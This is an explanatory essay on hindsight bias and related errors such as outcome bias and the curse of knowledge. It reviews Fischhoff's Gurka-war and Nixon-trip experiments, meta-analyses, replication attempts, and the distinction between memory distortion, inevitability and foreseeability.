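# Hindsight bias and creeping determinism in judging past forecasts

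## What hindsight bias is and how it differs from learning

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe that an event was more predictable than it was, because one now knows it happened. Suppose that in January a forecaster writes down a 20% chance that a certain airline will go bankrupt within the year. The airline goes bankrupt in October. A year later, a colleague asks what probability she had given, and she answers in good faith that it was about 50%. Ordinary forgetting could explain one such error, but not why errors across many people and many forecasts tend to be in the direction of the actual outcome.

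Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers on it and describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. People may misremember their own forecast, feel that the outcome had to happen, or believe they could have seen it coming.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). *Outcome knowledge* is knowing how things turned out. A foresight judgment is an estimate that someone makes without it, and a hindsight judgment is an estimate about the same earlier moment by someone who has it. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable *creeping determinism*. He chose the word "creeping" to distinguish it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever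 happens has to happen. Few people who look back on a bankruptcy or a war hold that belief, but they still tend to come to see the outcome as inevitable without noticing the change.

The forecaster's 20% was a *probability forecast*, her estimate of how likely the event was. The bankruptcy does not prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But a whole run of such forecasts can be wrong. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to fifty events, about ten should happen. If twenty of this forecaster's fifty events happen, her low forecasts are too low and she ought to raise them. Suppose, however, that she misremembers having given 50% to the twenty events that happened and 10% to the thirty that did not. She would then believe that nothing she thought unlikely had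 ever occurred. If she drew a lesson from that, she would lower her low forecasts further when she needs to raise them.

Fischhoff describes a similar result from an early study of people who had forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Too many of the events they had called very unlikely took place, yet almost none of the events they later *remembered* calling unlikely had.

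### Two ways of measuring it

Researchers mostly use one of two experimental designs. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their forecast. The researcher can then measure how far the recalled forecast is from the original. In a 2025 example, *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes*, players rated their confidence in the winner an hour before a match and tried to recall that rating once they knew the result.

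The method also works with plain facts. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls having guessed 80. To separate bias from bad memory, experimenters include control questions whose answers they never reveal. People misremember their guesses on those too, but their errors go both toward and away from the correct answer.

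The hypothetical design needs no earlier forecast. One group reads about the airline as it stood in January and estimates the chance of bankruptcy. A second group reads the same pages, learns that the airline failed, and estimates what it would have said without knowing that. If the second group's estimate is higher on average, the difference measures the bias. The design can't show bias in any single person, because nobody in the second group made an earlier forecast to compare with, but this also means nobody can simply remember and repeat an old number. It also matches the situation of most reviewers, historians and jurors, who come to a case after it is over and have to imagine not knowing the outcome.

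### What an outcome can properly teach

People should know more after an event than before it, because outcomes carry information. Someone who changed no beliefs on hearing of the airline's collapse would have failed to learn from it.

Fischhoff took the objection seriously and illustrated it with a historical episode from his experiments, the war between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. If a judge knows of four such struggles, indistinguishable from one another, and the Gurkas won two of them, the judge's probability for a Gurka victory is 50%. Fischhoff says that the judge may properly raise this probability after learning that the Gurkas won a fifth struggle. A judge going by simple frequency would raise it to three in five, or 60%.

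The 60% applies to a sixth battle. Less obviously, it also applies to the underlying strength of the two sides all along, since the fifth result is evidence of how good the Gurkas had been from the start. But before the fifth battle, the judge had seen two wins and two losses and should have put the Gurkas' chances at 50%. No later victory can change that. A critic who says after the fifth battle that any competent observer would have put the Gurkas at 60%, or at 90%, is attributing to earlier observers information they did not have.

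Roese and Vohs argue that knowledge of an outcome is useful when people apply it to present actions and future plans, but liable to mislead when they apply it to the past, especially to judge someone who didn't have it. Their example is a malpractice suit in which a physician saw nothing wrong in an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumor, and a second physician testifies that the first should have spotted it in the earlier one. Doctors should use the later X-ray to treat the patient now, but it is no good for judging what the first physician could have seen.

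The battles are a simple case because they repeat. Most events that people argue over afterward happen once, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was. This makes it hard to tell whether someone who rates an outcome as likely after hearing that it happened has learned something or has fallen for creeping determinism. To get around this, Fischhoff asked some participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and others to estimate how students who did not know it had answered. People who know they have learned from an outcome should be able to set the lesson aside when asked, but the participants largely could not.

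In the *Hindsight bias* section of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says he contributed tasks that show the bias as distinct from the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, still emphasizes awareness, locating the bias in people's failure to realize how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. On this view, the forecaster's mistake is to believe she had thought all along that the airline was in such bad shape. She can still conclude that it was in worse shape than she had thought.

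### Outcome bias and the curse of knowledge

Two related errors also come from knowing too much. The first, *outcome bias*, is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) distinguish it from hindsight bias with the example of a risky operation that kills the patient. Hindsight bias leads an observer to exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, while outcome bias leads an observer to think worse of the decision to operate or of the surgeon.

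People can have outcome bias without hindsight bias, and the standard experiment depends on this. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation. Because the story states the risk, readers don't have to judge how foreseeable a death was, and whether the operation succeeds should make no difference to how good the decision was. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), twenty undergraduates rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

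The original sample was tiny, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found a wider gap, with the physician's decision rated 1.81 when it succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Most of these participants thought they should take the outcome into account. Outcome bias is therefore somewhat different from hindsight bias, since many people who commit it would defend it if challenged. But the 44 participants who thought they should not consider the outcome still rated successful decisions higher.

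Hindsight bias and outcome bias can occur together. Baron and Hershey thought that part of an outcome's effect on evaluations might come from hindsight bias. For example, if a patient dies after surgery, the death seems to have been foreseeable, so the decision to operate seems reckless. Blank and colleagues looked for this effect in British and German opinions of the decision to give London the 2012 Olympics and did not find it. People's views of the decision were related separately to how successful they thought the Games had been and to how foreseeable they thought the result was. This was one survey about one fairly happy event, and Blank and colleagues expect the relation between the two biases to vary from case to case.

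The other related bias, the *curse of knowledge*, is broader than hindsight bias. It is the difficulty that better-informed people have in ignoring what they know when they predict the judgments of people who know less. The extra knowledge need not be of an outcome. For example, a teacher may overestimate how clear a lesson is to beginners. In hindsight bias, the less-informed person is often one's earlier self. Bernstein and colleagues treat hindsight bias, outcome bias and the curse of knowledge as variants of the same difficulty in reasoning from a naive point of view while holding privileged information.

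The name became familiar through Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from an investment report. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average prediction. Their guesses leaned toward the true earnings. Camerer and colleagues expressed the lean as a weight *w*:

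guess = *w* × (actual earnings) + (1 − *w*) × (average prediction of the uninformed)

The weight *w* measures the curse of knowledge, from 0 for a person who has none to 1 for a person who assumes that everyone else knows the answer. If uninformed students predicted earnings of $3.40 a share on average and the company earned $3.66, an informed student who guesses that they predicted $3.53 has a *w* of one half, because the guess is halfway between the two figures. Telling people the right answer after each guess did not shrink the bias. Having them trade assets whose value depended on the uninformed students' predictions cut it by about half.

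For example, one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, mentioned in its report that an acquisition had lowered 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. The sentence about the acquisition stands out to a reader who knows this, and that reader can easily assume it stood out to everyone at the time.

### When the outcome exposes a misreading

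The distinction so far has been that learning from an outcome changes beliefs about the world, while hindsight bias also changes the earlier judgment. This distinction is harder to apply when the outcome reveals that people misread the evidence available at the time.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a case in which an outcome properly changes someone's view of what the old evidence supported. An analyst has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write the formula for one step of the calculation. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst considers the two versions equally likely and so is 50% confident that a particular exposed person will get the disease. The person gets it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence,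 the analyst should now be 99.9% sure that 0.999 was the right reading of the data.

Hedden gives a second argument for the same conclusion. People who judge a past decision rarely have all the evidence that the decision maker had. For example, a juror in a derailment case reads a summary, while a long-time railroad employee saw the track. The derailment is some reason to think that the evidence the juror didn't see was worrying. Baron and Hershey had allowed for this in their own account of outcomes, and the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decision-making.

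I think that Hedden is right about the principle, and that it excuses much less than it seems to.

In the airline example, the forecaster might have been unsure whether the accounts supported a 15% or a 25% chance of bankruptcy and, giving each reading equal weight, estimated 20%. If the airline then fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 25% reading to 62.5%, and her best estimate of what the accounts supported rises from 20% to a little over 21%. For the failure to justify raising that estimate to 50%, she would have needed much greater doubt at the outset, such as a 40% belief that the accounts supported a 50% chance of bankruptcy and a 60% belief that they supported no chance. Hedden's analyst can revise an estimate so far only because the two versions of the formula give probabilities at opposite ends of the scale.

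Hedden calls the defense partial and allows that people may shift further than the evidence warrants, or shift to protect their self-esteem. The earnings experiment suggests that they do shift too far. Students who had not seen the actual earnings guessed the first group's average without systematic error. Students who had seen the earnings did worse, even though they stood to earn money for accuracy. If they had been using the extra knowledge to make a sound inference about what the reports supported, it should have helped.

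*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay that extends Hedden's argument, shows that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure how confident they were should raise their estimate of that earlier confidence when they learn that the event happened. A forecaster who has lost her notes might think, "I'm usually good at this, so I probably gave it a fair chance." Her reasoning is sensible, but her conclusion is wrong if she wrote 20%. The essay makes an exception for people who are certain what their earlier judgment was, and a written number removes most of the doubt the argument depends on.

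Hedden's analyst may well be right that the data pointed strongly to cancer, but would be wrong to say "I was fairly sure it would be cancer," since the analyst's confidence was 50%. Even the first claim should be checked by looking up the formula, not by relying on the patient's outcome. If the correct version gives 0.001 after all, the patient was the one case in a thousand, and the outcome was misleading. The X-ray dispute can be checked in a similar way, by showing the earlier film to radiologists who do not know that a tumor followed and seeing whether they find it.

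## The first experiments and their replications

Like the X-ray check, Fischhoff's 1975 experiments compared people who knew how a case ended with people who did not. The experiments were part of his doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He chose events that his students were unlikely to know about and let only some of the students read how each event had ended.

### Four endings to one war

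The account of each event was about 150 words long. The best-known account, from a history of nineteenth-century Britain, describes the war with the Gurkas. Hastings, the governor-general of India, sets out to stop Gurka raids on British territory. The Gurkas have only some 12,000 men, but they are brave and know how to fight in the mountains. The British commanders are used to the plains, where a resolute attack makes the enemy run. Heat and cold wear down the troops, and the officers learn caution only after serious setbacks. The account stops before the war ends and is followed by four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement, and a stalemate with one.

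The other accounts dealt with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy patients, "Mrs. Dewar" and "George".

Fischhoff randomly divided the readers of each account into five groups. The Before group read only the account. Each of the four After groups also read a sentence that gave one of the four endings as the true one. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account, with the four numbers adding up to 100%. Here are the average answers of 100 English-speaking students for the Gurka account, with 20 in each group.

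| Ending the students read | British victory | Gurka victory | Stalemate, no settlement | Stalemate, settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Before group) | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | **57.2%** | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurka victory | 30.3% | **38.4%** | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | **48.0%** | 9.9% |
| Stalemate, settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | **27.0%** |

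The British won, so three of the four After groups had read a false ending. Each group still judged the ending it had read more likely than any other group did, although the same 150 words can hardly have been good evidence for all four endings.

Fischhoff ran the experiment twice with the Gurka account, twice with the Atlanta account and once with each patient's story, using different students for each repeat. This gave 24 comparisons between a Before group and an After group, and in all of them the After group gave the reported ending a higher probability. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The largest was for a British victory, 33.8% against 57.2%, so quoting only that result makes the effect look about twice as big as it usually was.

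Learning that an ending had happened raised its estimated probability most when the ending had seemed unlikely. In one Atlanta class, the Before group gave the least likely ending 11.2%, and students who read that it had happened gave it 30.6%. The odds rose by a factor of 3.5, from about 1:8 to about 1:2.3. The most likely ending rose only from 43.8% to 50.8%, a factor of 1.3 in odds. The average factor was about 2. Some of this pattern may be noise, because if the Before group happened to guess low for an ending, that ending would look unlikely and its later rise would look large.

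Even so, only 2.1% of the After students gave the reported ending a probability of 100%, and most still thought that things could have gone another way.

### Which facts seemed to matter

Students also rated how relevant each fact in the account had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking class of 80, students who had read no ending gave an average rating of 4.28 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average was 5.78 among students who read that the British had won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkas had won. This makes sense, since learning from defeats would help explain a British victory. Other differences are harder to explain. The difficulty of even finding the enemy in the mountains would seem to favor the Gurkas, yet its average rating was 5.72 among students who read of a British victory and 3.72 among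 those who read of a Gurka one. With about sixteen students in a group, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Judging a fact more relevant after learning the outcome can be reasonable, since a fact that explains a British victory matters more if the British won. The mistake would be to think that the fact had seemed just as relevant beforehand.

### Trying to ignore the ending

In the next experiment, 80 statistics students read all four accounts, each with an ending, and answered as they would have "had you not known what happened". Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points above those of the earlier Before groups. For students who had no such instruction, the gap was 10.8 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The endings also still affected which facts the students judged relevant. Those who read of a British victory thought they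 would have seen the importance of the sharp reverses without knowing the outcome.

The rise varied widely between the accounts. Averaged over the four endings, it was about 14 points for George, 13 for Mrs. Dewar, 8 for Atlanta and only 1 for the Gurka war. For two of the four Gurka endings, students who knew the ending gave it a lower probability than the Before group had. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. The comparison was also looser than in the first experiment, because he reused the earlier Before groups, some of them from a different university.

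In a third experiment, Fischhoff added guessers who had not been told the ending. Ninety-four students from another statistics class guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Guessers who had been told an ending gave it estimates 8.7 points higher on average than those who had not, and their estimates were higher in 14 of 16 comparisons. For the Gurka account, the difference was now about 9 points.

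The result swung from 1 point to 9 on the same account, which shows how unstable results are with fifteen to twenty-two people in a group. The case for the effect in 1975 rested on the agreement of many small comparisons, none of which would have been convincing alone.

The third experiment comes closest to what a historian or an investigator does, because the students were judging what other people had thought. They seem to have attributed to others roughly the answers they believed they would have given themselves. Students who knew an ending also wrote down more reasons for their estimates than students who did not, so good arguments for a reconstruction of what others thought are no sign that it is accurate.

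### Remembering forecasts of Nixon's trips

These experiments concerned forecasts that the students had never made. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) used the memory design instead. In February 1972, shortly before President Nixon flew to China, students in Jerusalem gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of the trip, such as a meeting with Mao or a permanent American diplomatic mission in Peking. Students also made forecasts for Nixon's trip to the Soviet Union in May, where the possible outcomes included a joint space program and the arrest of Soviet Jews who tried to speak to him.

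Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the same students unexpectedly received the questionnaire again, with the items in a different order, and had to repeat their original numbers. Those who could not remember were to write what they would have said on the eve of the trip. Finally, all the students marked which events they believed had happened. This last step was useful because students often disagreed with each other and with the newspapers about what had taken place.

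About three-quarters of the students erred mostly upward when they recalled their forecasts of events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when two weeks had passed and 84% when three to six months had. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical answers:

recalled probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

A student who had given an event 20% would thus recall about 61% if the event seemed to have happened. By this standard, the airline forecaster who turned 20% into 50% was not unusual. The line is rough because some of the points used to draw it come from five or fewer judgments.

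Forecasts of things that had not happened were less distorted. Only 57% of the students mostly recalled these as lower than they had been, not reliably more than half, and in one class most students erred the other way. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may take less notice of what fails to happen. They also pointed out that, with these trips, nobody could be sure in February that Nixon would go at all, which lowered the chance of every outcome. Once he had gone, that doubt was easy to forget, so all the outcomes might seem to have been more likely than they had looked at the time.

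The students' original forecasts were quite good, except at the low end. They reported that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. The forecasts they later recalled contained almost no such surprises.

The study has two weaknesses. Only 53% of the forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire, and few of the rest answered by mail. Fischhoff and Beyth also mostly recorded the direction of people's errors, not their size. However, a comparison with 64 students who had made no forecast supports the result. These students gave the numbers they thought they would have given, and their answers leaned toward the outcome about as often as the forecasters' did, so writing down a forecast gave little protection to students who could no longer look at it.

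### Results that surprise nobody

Scientists may face the same problem when they read each other's results. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, had people read descriptions of experiments. Some readers were told the result of the first trial and estimated how likely further trials were to repeat it. The others were not told, and made the same estimate for each possible result, supposing that the first trial had produced it. Readers who knew the result thought it more likely to recur than the others did.

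This design answers the objection that people ought to learn from outcomes. A first result is good evidence about the next one, but both groups could use it, since one group knew the result and the other was supposing it. The informed readers were more confident only because they knew the result was real. A finding that seems sure to recur is not very surprising, and a reader who feels this way about most findings may wonder why the experiments were needed.

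### How large the effect is

By 1991 there were enough studies to combine in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and reported an average effect of *r* = 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and reported *d* = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The later figure is more than twice the earlier one mostly because the two are in different units.

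The statistic *d* is the difference between the average answers of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A *d* of 0 means that knowing the outcome makes no difference. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that about 65% of the people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. In Fischhoff's first experiment the share was slightly over 70%, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.5. The statistic *r* is a correlation, here between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate, and it runs on a scale that ends at 1. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

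*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

An *r* of 0.17 therefore equals a *d* of about 0.35.

The remaining gap of 0.04 has several possible explanations. The two teams pooled different sets of studies. Guilbault and colleagues' figure of 0.39 also leaves out effects whose size was missing. If papers tend to omit the numbers when they find no effect, excluding those results raises the average.

The choice of materials matters more. Both teams found larger effects with almanac questions, which test general knowledge, such as the number of keys on a piano. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects with real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. An average over all studies therefore depends on how many used almanac questions. The figure of 0.39 is probably somewhat high for the disputes that matter most, such as those over wars or failed companies,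 because they concern real events with good or bad outcomes. It may also be too high because only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and thought it less worrying than the literature commonly assumed. They estimated how many people would make a different decision because of it. Their estimate ranged from nobody to a maximum of between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. The effect of a small average shift depends on where people start. If jurors must think an accident 50% likely before calling it foreseeable, a shift of ten percentage points can change the decision of a juror who started at 45% but not of one who started at 5%.

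### Repeating the 1975 experiment

Most of the studies in these averages tested the same idea with new materials, and researchers rarely repeated the original experiments. In 2025 Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo counted only one published replication of Fischhoff's 1975 paper before their own.

The earlier replication paper was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, by Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021). They repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of *d* = 0.60. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with another 608 participants and found *d* = 0.40. Chen and colleagues call both "very close replications". They added a study on whether people show hindsight bias about the replicability of hindsight bias.

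Seda and colleagues also tried to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 431 people in Brazil, and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. The effect pooled across all their comparisons was only *d* = 0.12. They also tested whether depressive symptoms go with a stronger bias, as some memory studies suggest, and found no link. They concluded that the 1975 experiment has low replicability.

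FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications from a group that promotes reproducible research, lists two failures and one success for Fischhoff's paper. Besides the study by Seda and colleagues, the other failure is a 2024 study by Pinto, which also has depressive symptoms as its extension. The entry describes the main results of both studies in almost the same words, so they may well be reports of one project. In that case, there is one success and one failure. Even if the two failures are separate, the studies differ too much in size for a simple count of successes and failures to be a good guide.

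A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and it rises with sample size. If the true effect is *d* = 0.4, close to the 2004 average, a comparison between two groups of 20, the size Fischhoff typically used, would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only about one time in four. If Chen and colleagues and Seda and colleagues split their samples evenly among five groups, as in the original design, a single comparison would reach that threshold about 96% of the time in the larger study and 75% of the time in the smaller, Brazilian one. The Brazilian study could therefore have missed an average effect in any one comparison by chance.

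But bad luck in single comparisons does not explain the pooled figure. Pooling uses all the data, and the confidence interval that Seda and colleagues give for it runs from 0.07 to 0.37, so even its upper end is below the 2004 average and far below the 0.60 of the larger replication. The interval is odd because it excludes zero, although they report no difference, and its midpoint is well above 0.12. A minus sign missing from the lower figure would explain most of this. The upper figure would stay the same, and it suggests that the effect among these participants really was smaller.

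The reason is less clear. The Brazilian participants may have differed from the others, or the accounts may have lost something in translation. The choice of account could also matter a good deal. In Fischhoff's own version of this experiment, the patients' stories raised estimates by 13 or 14 points and the Gurka war by about 1, so a replication that relied heavily on the war could produce an effect near zero without contradicting the original.

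The claim of low replicability is too strong for this evidence. A crude average of the two results, weighted by the number of participants, is about *d* = 0.44, close to the meta-analytic estimates, though two results this far apart suggest that the effect varies with the people or the materials. The failure also concerns only the hypothetical design with neutral outcomes. Neither replication tested the experiment in which students misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips.

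## Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Research on hindsight bias has focused mainly on misremembered forecasts, such as those of Nixon's trips, and on outcomes that people judge more likely once they know them, such as those of the Gurka war. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) call these the "Big Two" in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*. They use "inevitable" and "foreseeable" together to describe the second effect, though they point to newer work that separates the two ideas.

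Many psychologists now treat inevitability, foreseeability and memory distortion as three components of hindsight bias. When the airline in the earlier example fails, "it was always going to go under" is a claim about the airline (inevitability), "I knew it would go under" is a claim about the speaker (foreseeability), and "I said it would go under" is a claim about what the speaker put on record (memory distortion).

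### How researchers measure each one

Memory distortion is recalling one's earlier forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. Measuring it takes a recorded forecast, so it requires the memory design. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024), in *Emotional aftermath of the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, had 272 Americans divide the 538 electoral votes among the candidates before the election. About three weeks later, the same people tried to recall their numbers. The score for each person was

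hindsight bias = |forecast − result| − |recalled forecast − result|

where the bars mean the size of the gap, whichever way it runs. In their illustration, a Trump supporter predicts that Trump will win 55% of the electoral votes. Trump wins 43%, and the supporter remembers having said about 45%. The original error was 12 points and the remembered error is 2, so the score is 10. For the airline forecaster who turned 20% into 50%, the result counts as 100% because the airline did fail, and her score is 80 − 50 = 30.

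Republicans showed more bias than Democrats about Biden's total. Part of that gap may come from the formula, because nobody can score higher than the size of their original error, and Republicans' original errors were probably larger. The formula also misses some memory errors. If the Trump supporter remembered having said 31%, his memory would be off by 24 points but his score would be zero.

Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen. Researchers can measure this belief by asking for a probability, as Fischhoff did, or by asking how much people agree with a statement such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible". In *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, Nestler, Blank and Von Collani use "creeping determinism" for this component of hindsight bias alone and connect it with the causes people find for an event.

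Foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, that the outcome would happen. A typical statement of the first kind is "I knew all along how the situation would turn out". Roese and Vohs give an example of the second, about a share that "was easily predictable when it was purchased". The airline forecaster did not know that the airline would fail, since she gave it a 20% chance of failing, but she may be right that she could have worked it out. Researchers usually average people's agreement with several such statements, so a high score can come from someone who claims to have foreseen the outcome or from someone who regrets not foreseeing it.

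Agreeing with any of these statements is not a bias in itself, since some outcomes are close to inevitable and some people do foresee them. To detect bias, a researcher needs to compare the ratings with ones made without knowledge of the outcome, as with probability estimates.

Believing that an outcome was inevitable doesn't logically imply believing that it was foreseeable, or vice versa. If an airline had hidden enormous debts, its failure would have been nearly certain, yet no outsider could have known. A fan can rightly expect a strong team to win a match that it could easily have lost. Scaling neural networks means improving them mainly with more computing power, more data and larger models. People who call its success obvious may mean that it had to work or that they knew it would.

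### Whether the components move separately

In *How many hindsight biases are there?*, Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008) used political elections to test whether the components of hindsight bias differ in people's answers as well as in concept. Three of their studies compared memory distortion with foreseeability, and a fourth compared memory distortion with inevitability, which they call necessity. In the first three, the two effects usually differed in size and sometimes in direction, with one component showing the usual bias and the other its reverse. They were also essentially uncorrelated, so voters who badly misremembered a forecast were about as likely as others to find the result foreseeable. Other variables also affected the two components differently. The fourth study found similar separations between memory distortion and inevitability.

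The lack of correlation is the weakest part of this evidence. A person's score for memory distortion may rest on only a few forecasts, and Blank, Musch and Pohl note that measures of hindsight bias are sometimes unreliable. Two unreliable measures can look unrelated even when the things they measure are related. Unreliable measurement does not so easily explain effects that run in opposite directions.

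Unlike election surveys, experiments let the researcher control what people learn. Nestler, Blank and Egloff (2010) found that people judged an outcome more inevitable when they had a meaningful explanation for it. When the outcome was a fictitious loss on a risky share purchase, people judged it less foreseeable afterward than beforehand. Explanations thus seem to mainly affect judgments of inevitability, while a wish to avoid blame may mainly affect judgments of foreseeability.

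### Separate components or stacked levels

Blank and colleagues treat memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability as separable and partly independent phenomena. Roese and Vohs accept the division but arrange the three as levels, each of which includes the one below it. In their account, memory distortion is at the bottom because it involves basic memory processes. Inevitability comes next and adds beliefs about what caused the event. Foreseeability is at the top and adds beliefs about one's own ability to understand the world.

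They argue that someone who believes "I knew that Obama would win in 2008" has a broad belief that suggests a narrower one, that Obama's victory had to happen. Under this arrangement, anything that strengthens the sense of having foreseen an event should tend to strengthen the sense that it was inevitable, but not the other way round. If the components were merely separate, there would be no reason to expect this one-way influence.

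There is little evidence that the components form levels. Roese and Vohs say that the empirical basis "remains sparse" and describe the 2010 experiments as a first step. Those experiments showed that a researcher can shift the components separately, which fits both accounts. To test the levels, a researcher would have to raise people's confidence in their own foresight without telling them anything new about the causes, and see whether the outcome also seemed more inevitable. The researcher would also have to give other people a good causal explanation and check that foreseeability did not change. That second result would be surprising, because a reader who has just learned exactly why an airline had to fail will often feel that the failure was easy to predict.

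It is also hard to see how foreseeability can include memory distortion. Many people who say they saw a bankruptcy coming never made a forecast, so they have none to misremember.

### Inevitable but unforeseen

Blank and Nestler (2006), in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, questioned 101 people online about Leipzig's failed application to host the 2012 Olympics. Those who had favored the application and committed themselves to it took the loss personally. They tended to see it as inevitable and also as something they could not have foreseen.

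The disappointed supporters don't fit on a single scale from "no hindsight bias" to "a lot of hindsight bias", because they found the bid's failure more inevitable but less foreseeable. The result is also awkward for the levels. If a lower sense of foresight tends to reduce the sense of inevitability, these supporters should have found the failure less inevitable. Roese and Vohs could reply that disappointment directly raised the sense of inevitability by more than the drop in foreseeability lowered it. That is possible, but a model that allows it is difficult to refute with a survey. The study was also small, and nobody assigned people to support the bid, so supporters may have differed from the others in what they knew about it.

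Earlier studies of painful outcomes had disagreed, some finding less hindsight bias than usual and others more. One possible explanation was that people deny having foreseen a bad outcome they could have prevented, but call it inevitable if they could not have prevented it. Another was that the studies had measured different components of hindsight bias. Blank and Peters (2010), in *Controllability and hindsight components*, varied both factors independently in an experiment with 210 people. The results strongly supported the second explanation, though people's control over the outcome also had some influence. Anyone comparing two studies of hindsight bias should therefore first check which question the participants answered.

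### People with depressive symptoms

The components can also vary together. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, Groß, Blank and Bayen (2017) asked students with varying levels of depressive symptoms to imagine themselves in sixteen everyday situations, half with good endings and half with bad ones. In one, they arrive at a seaside hotel in France where they booked a room online. The room is either better than the pictures, with a balcony and a basket of fruit, or small and shabby, without the expected sea view.

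In the first experiment, 60 students at Düsseldorf rated how foreseeable and how inevitable each ending was, on scales from 0 to 100. Students with more depressive symptoms judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, more foreseeable and more inevitable. Ratings of how foreseeable a bad ending was rose by an average of 0.74 points for each extra point on a standard depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 63. Kermani, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Upon "Hindsight Bias in Depression"*, repeated the analysis and got similar figures. They used the original data, so they checked the calculations but not whether other students would answer the same way.

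Students in that experiment gave their ratings only after they learned the endings, so a student who always expects shabby hotel rooms could call a shabby room foreseeable without any hindsight bias. In a second experiment, 75 students gave ratings both before and after they heard what happened. The Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say 'I Saw It Coming'* reports that students with few symptoms of depression rated bad outcomes as hardly foreseeable and not inevitable. Among students with more symptoms, all three components leaned toward the bad outcome. They rated it as more foreseeable and more inevitable, and they recalled their earlier expectations as more negative.

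The difference between the two beliefs is usually explained by how they protect people. Believing "I couldn't have known" reduces blame, while believing "it had to happen" reduces disappointment. Students with more symptoms gave up the first belief but kept the second, which Groß and colleagues interpret as helplessness because the situations were partly under the person's control.

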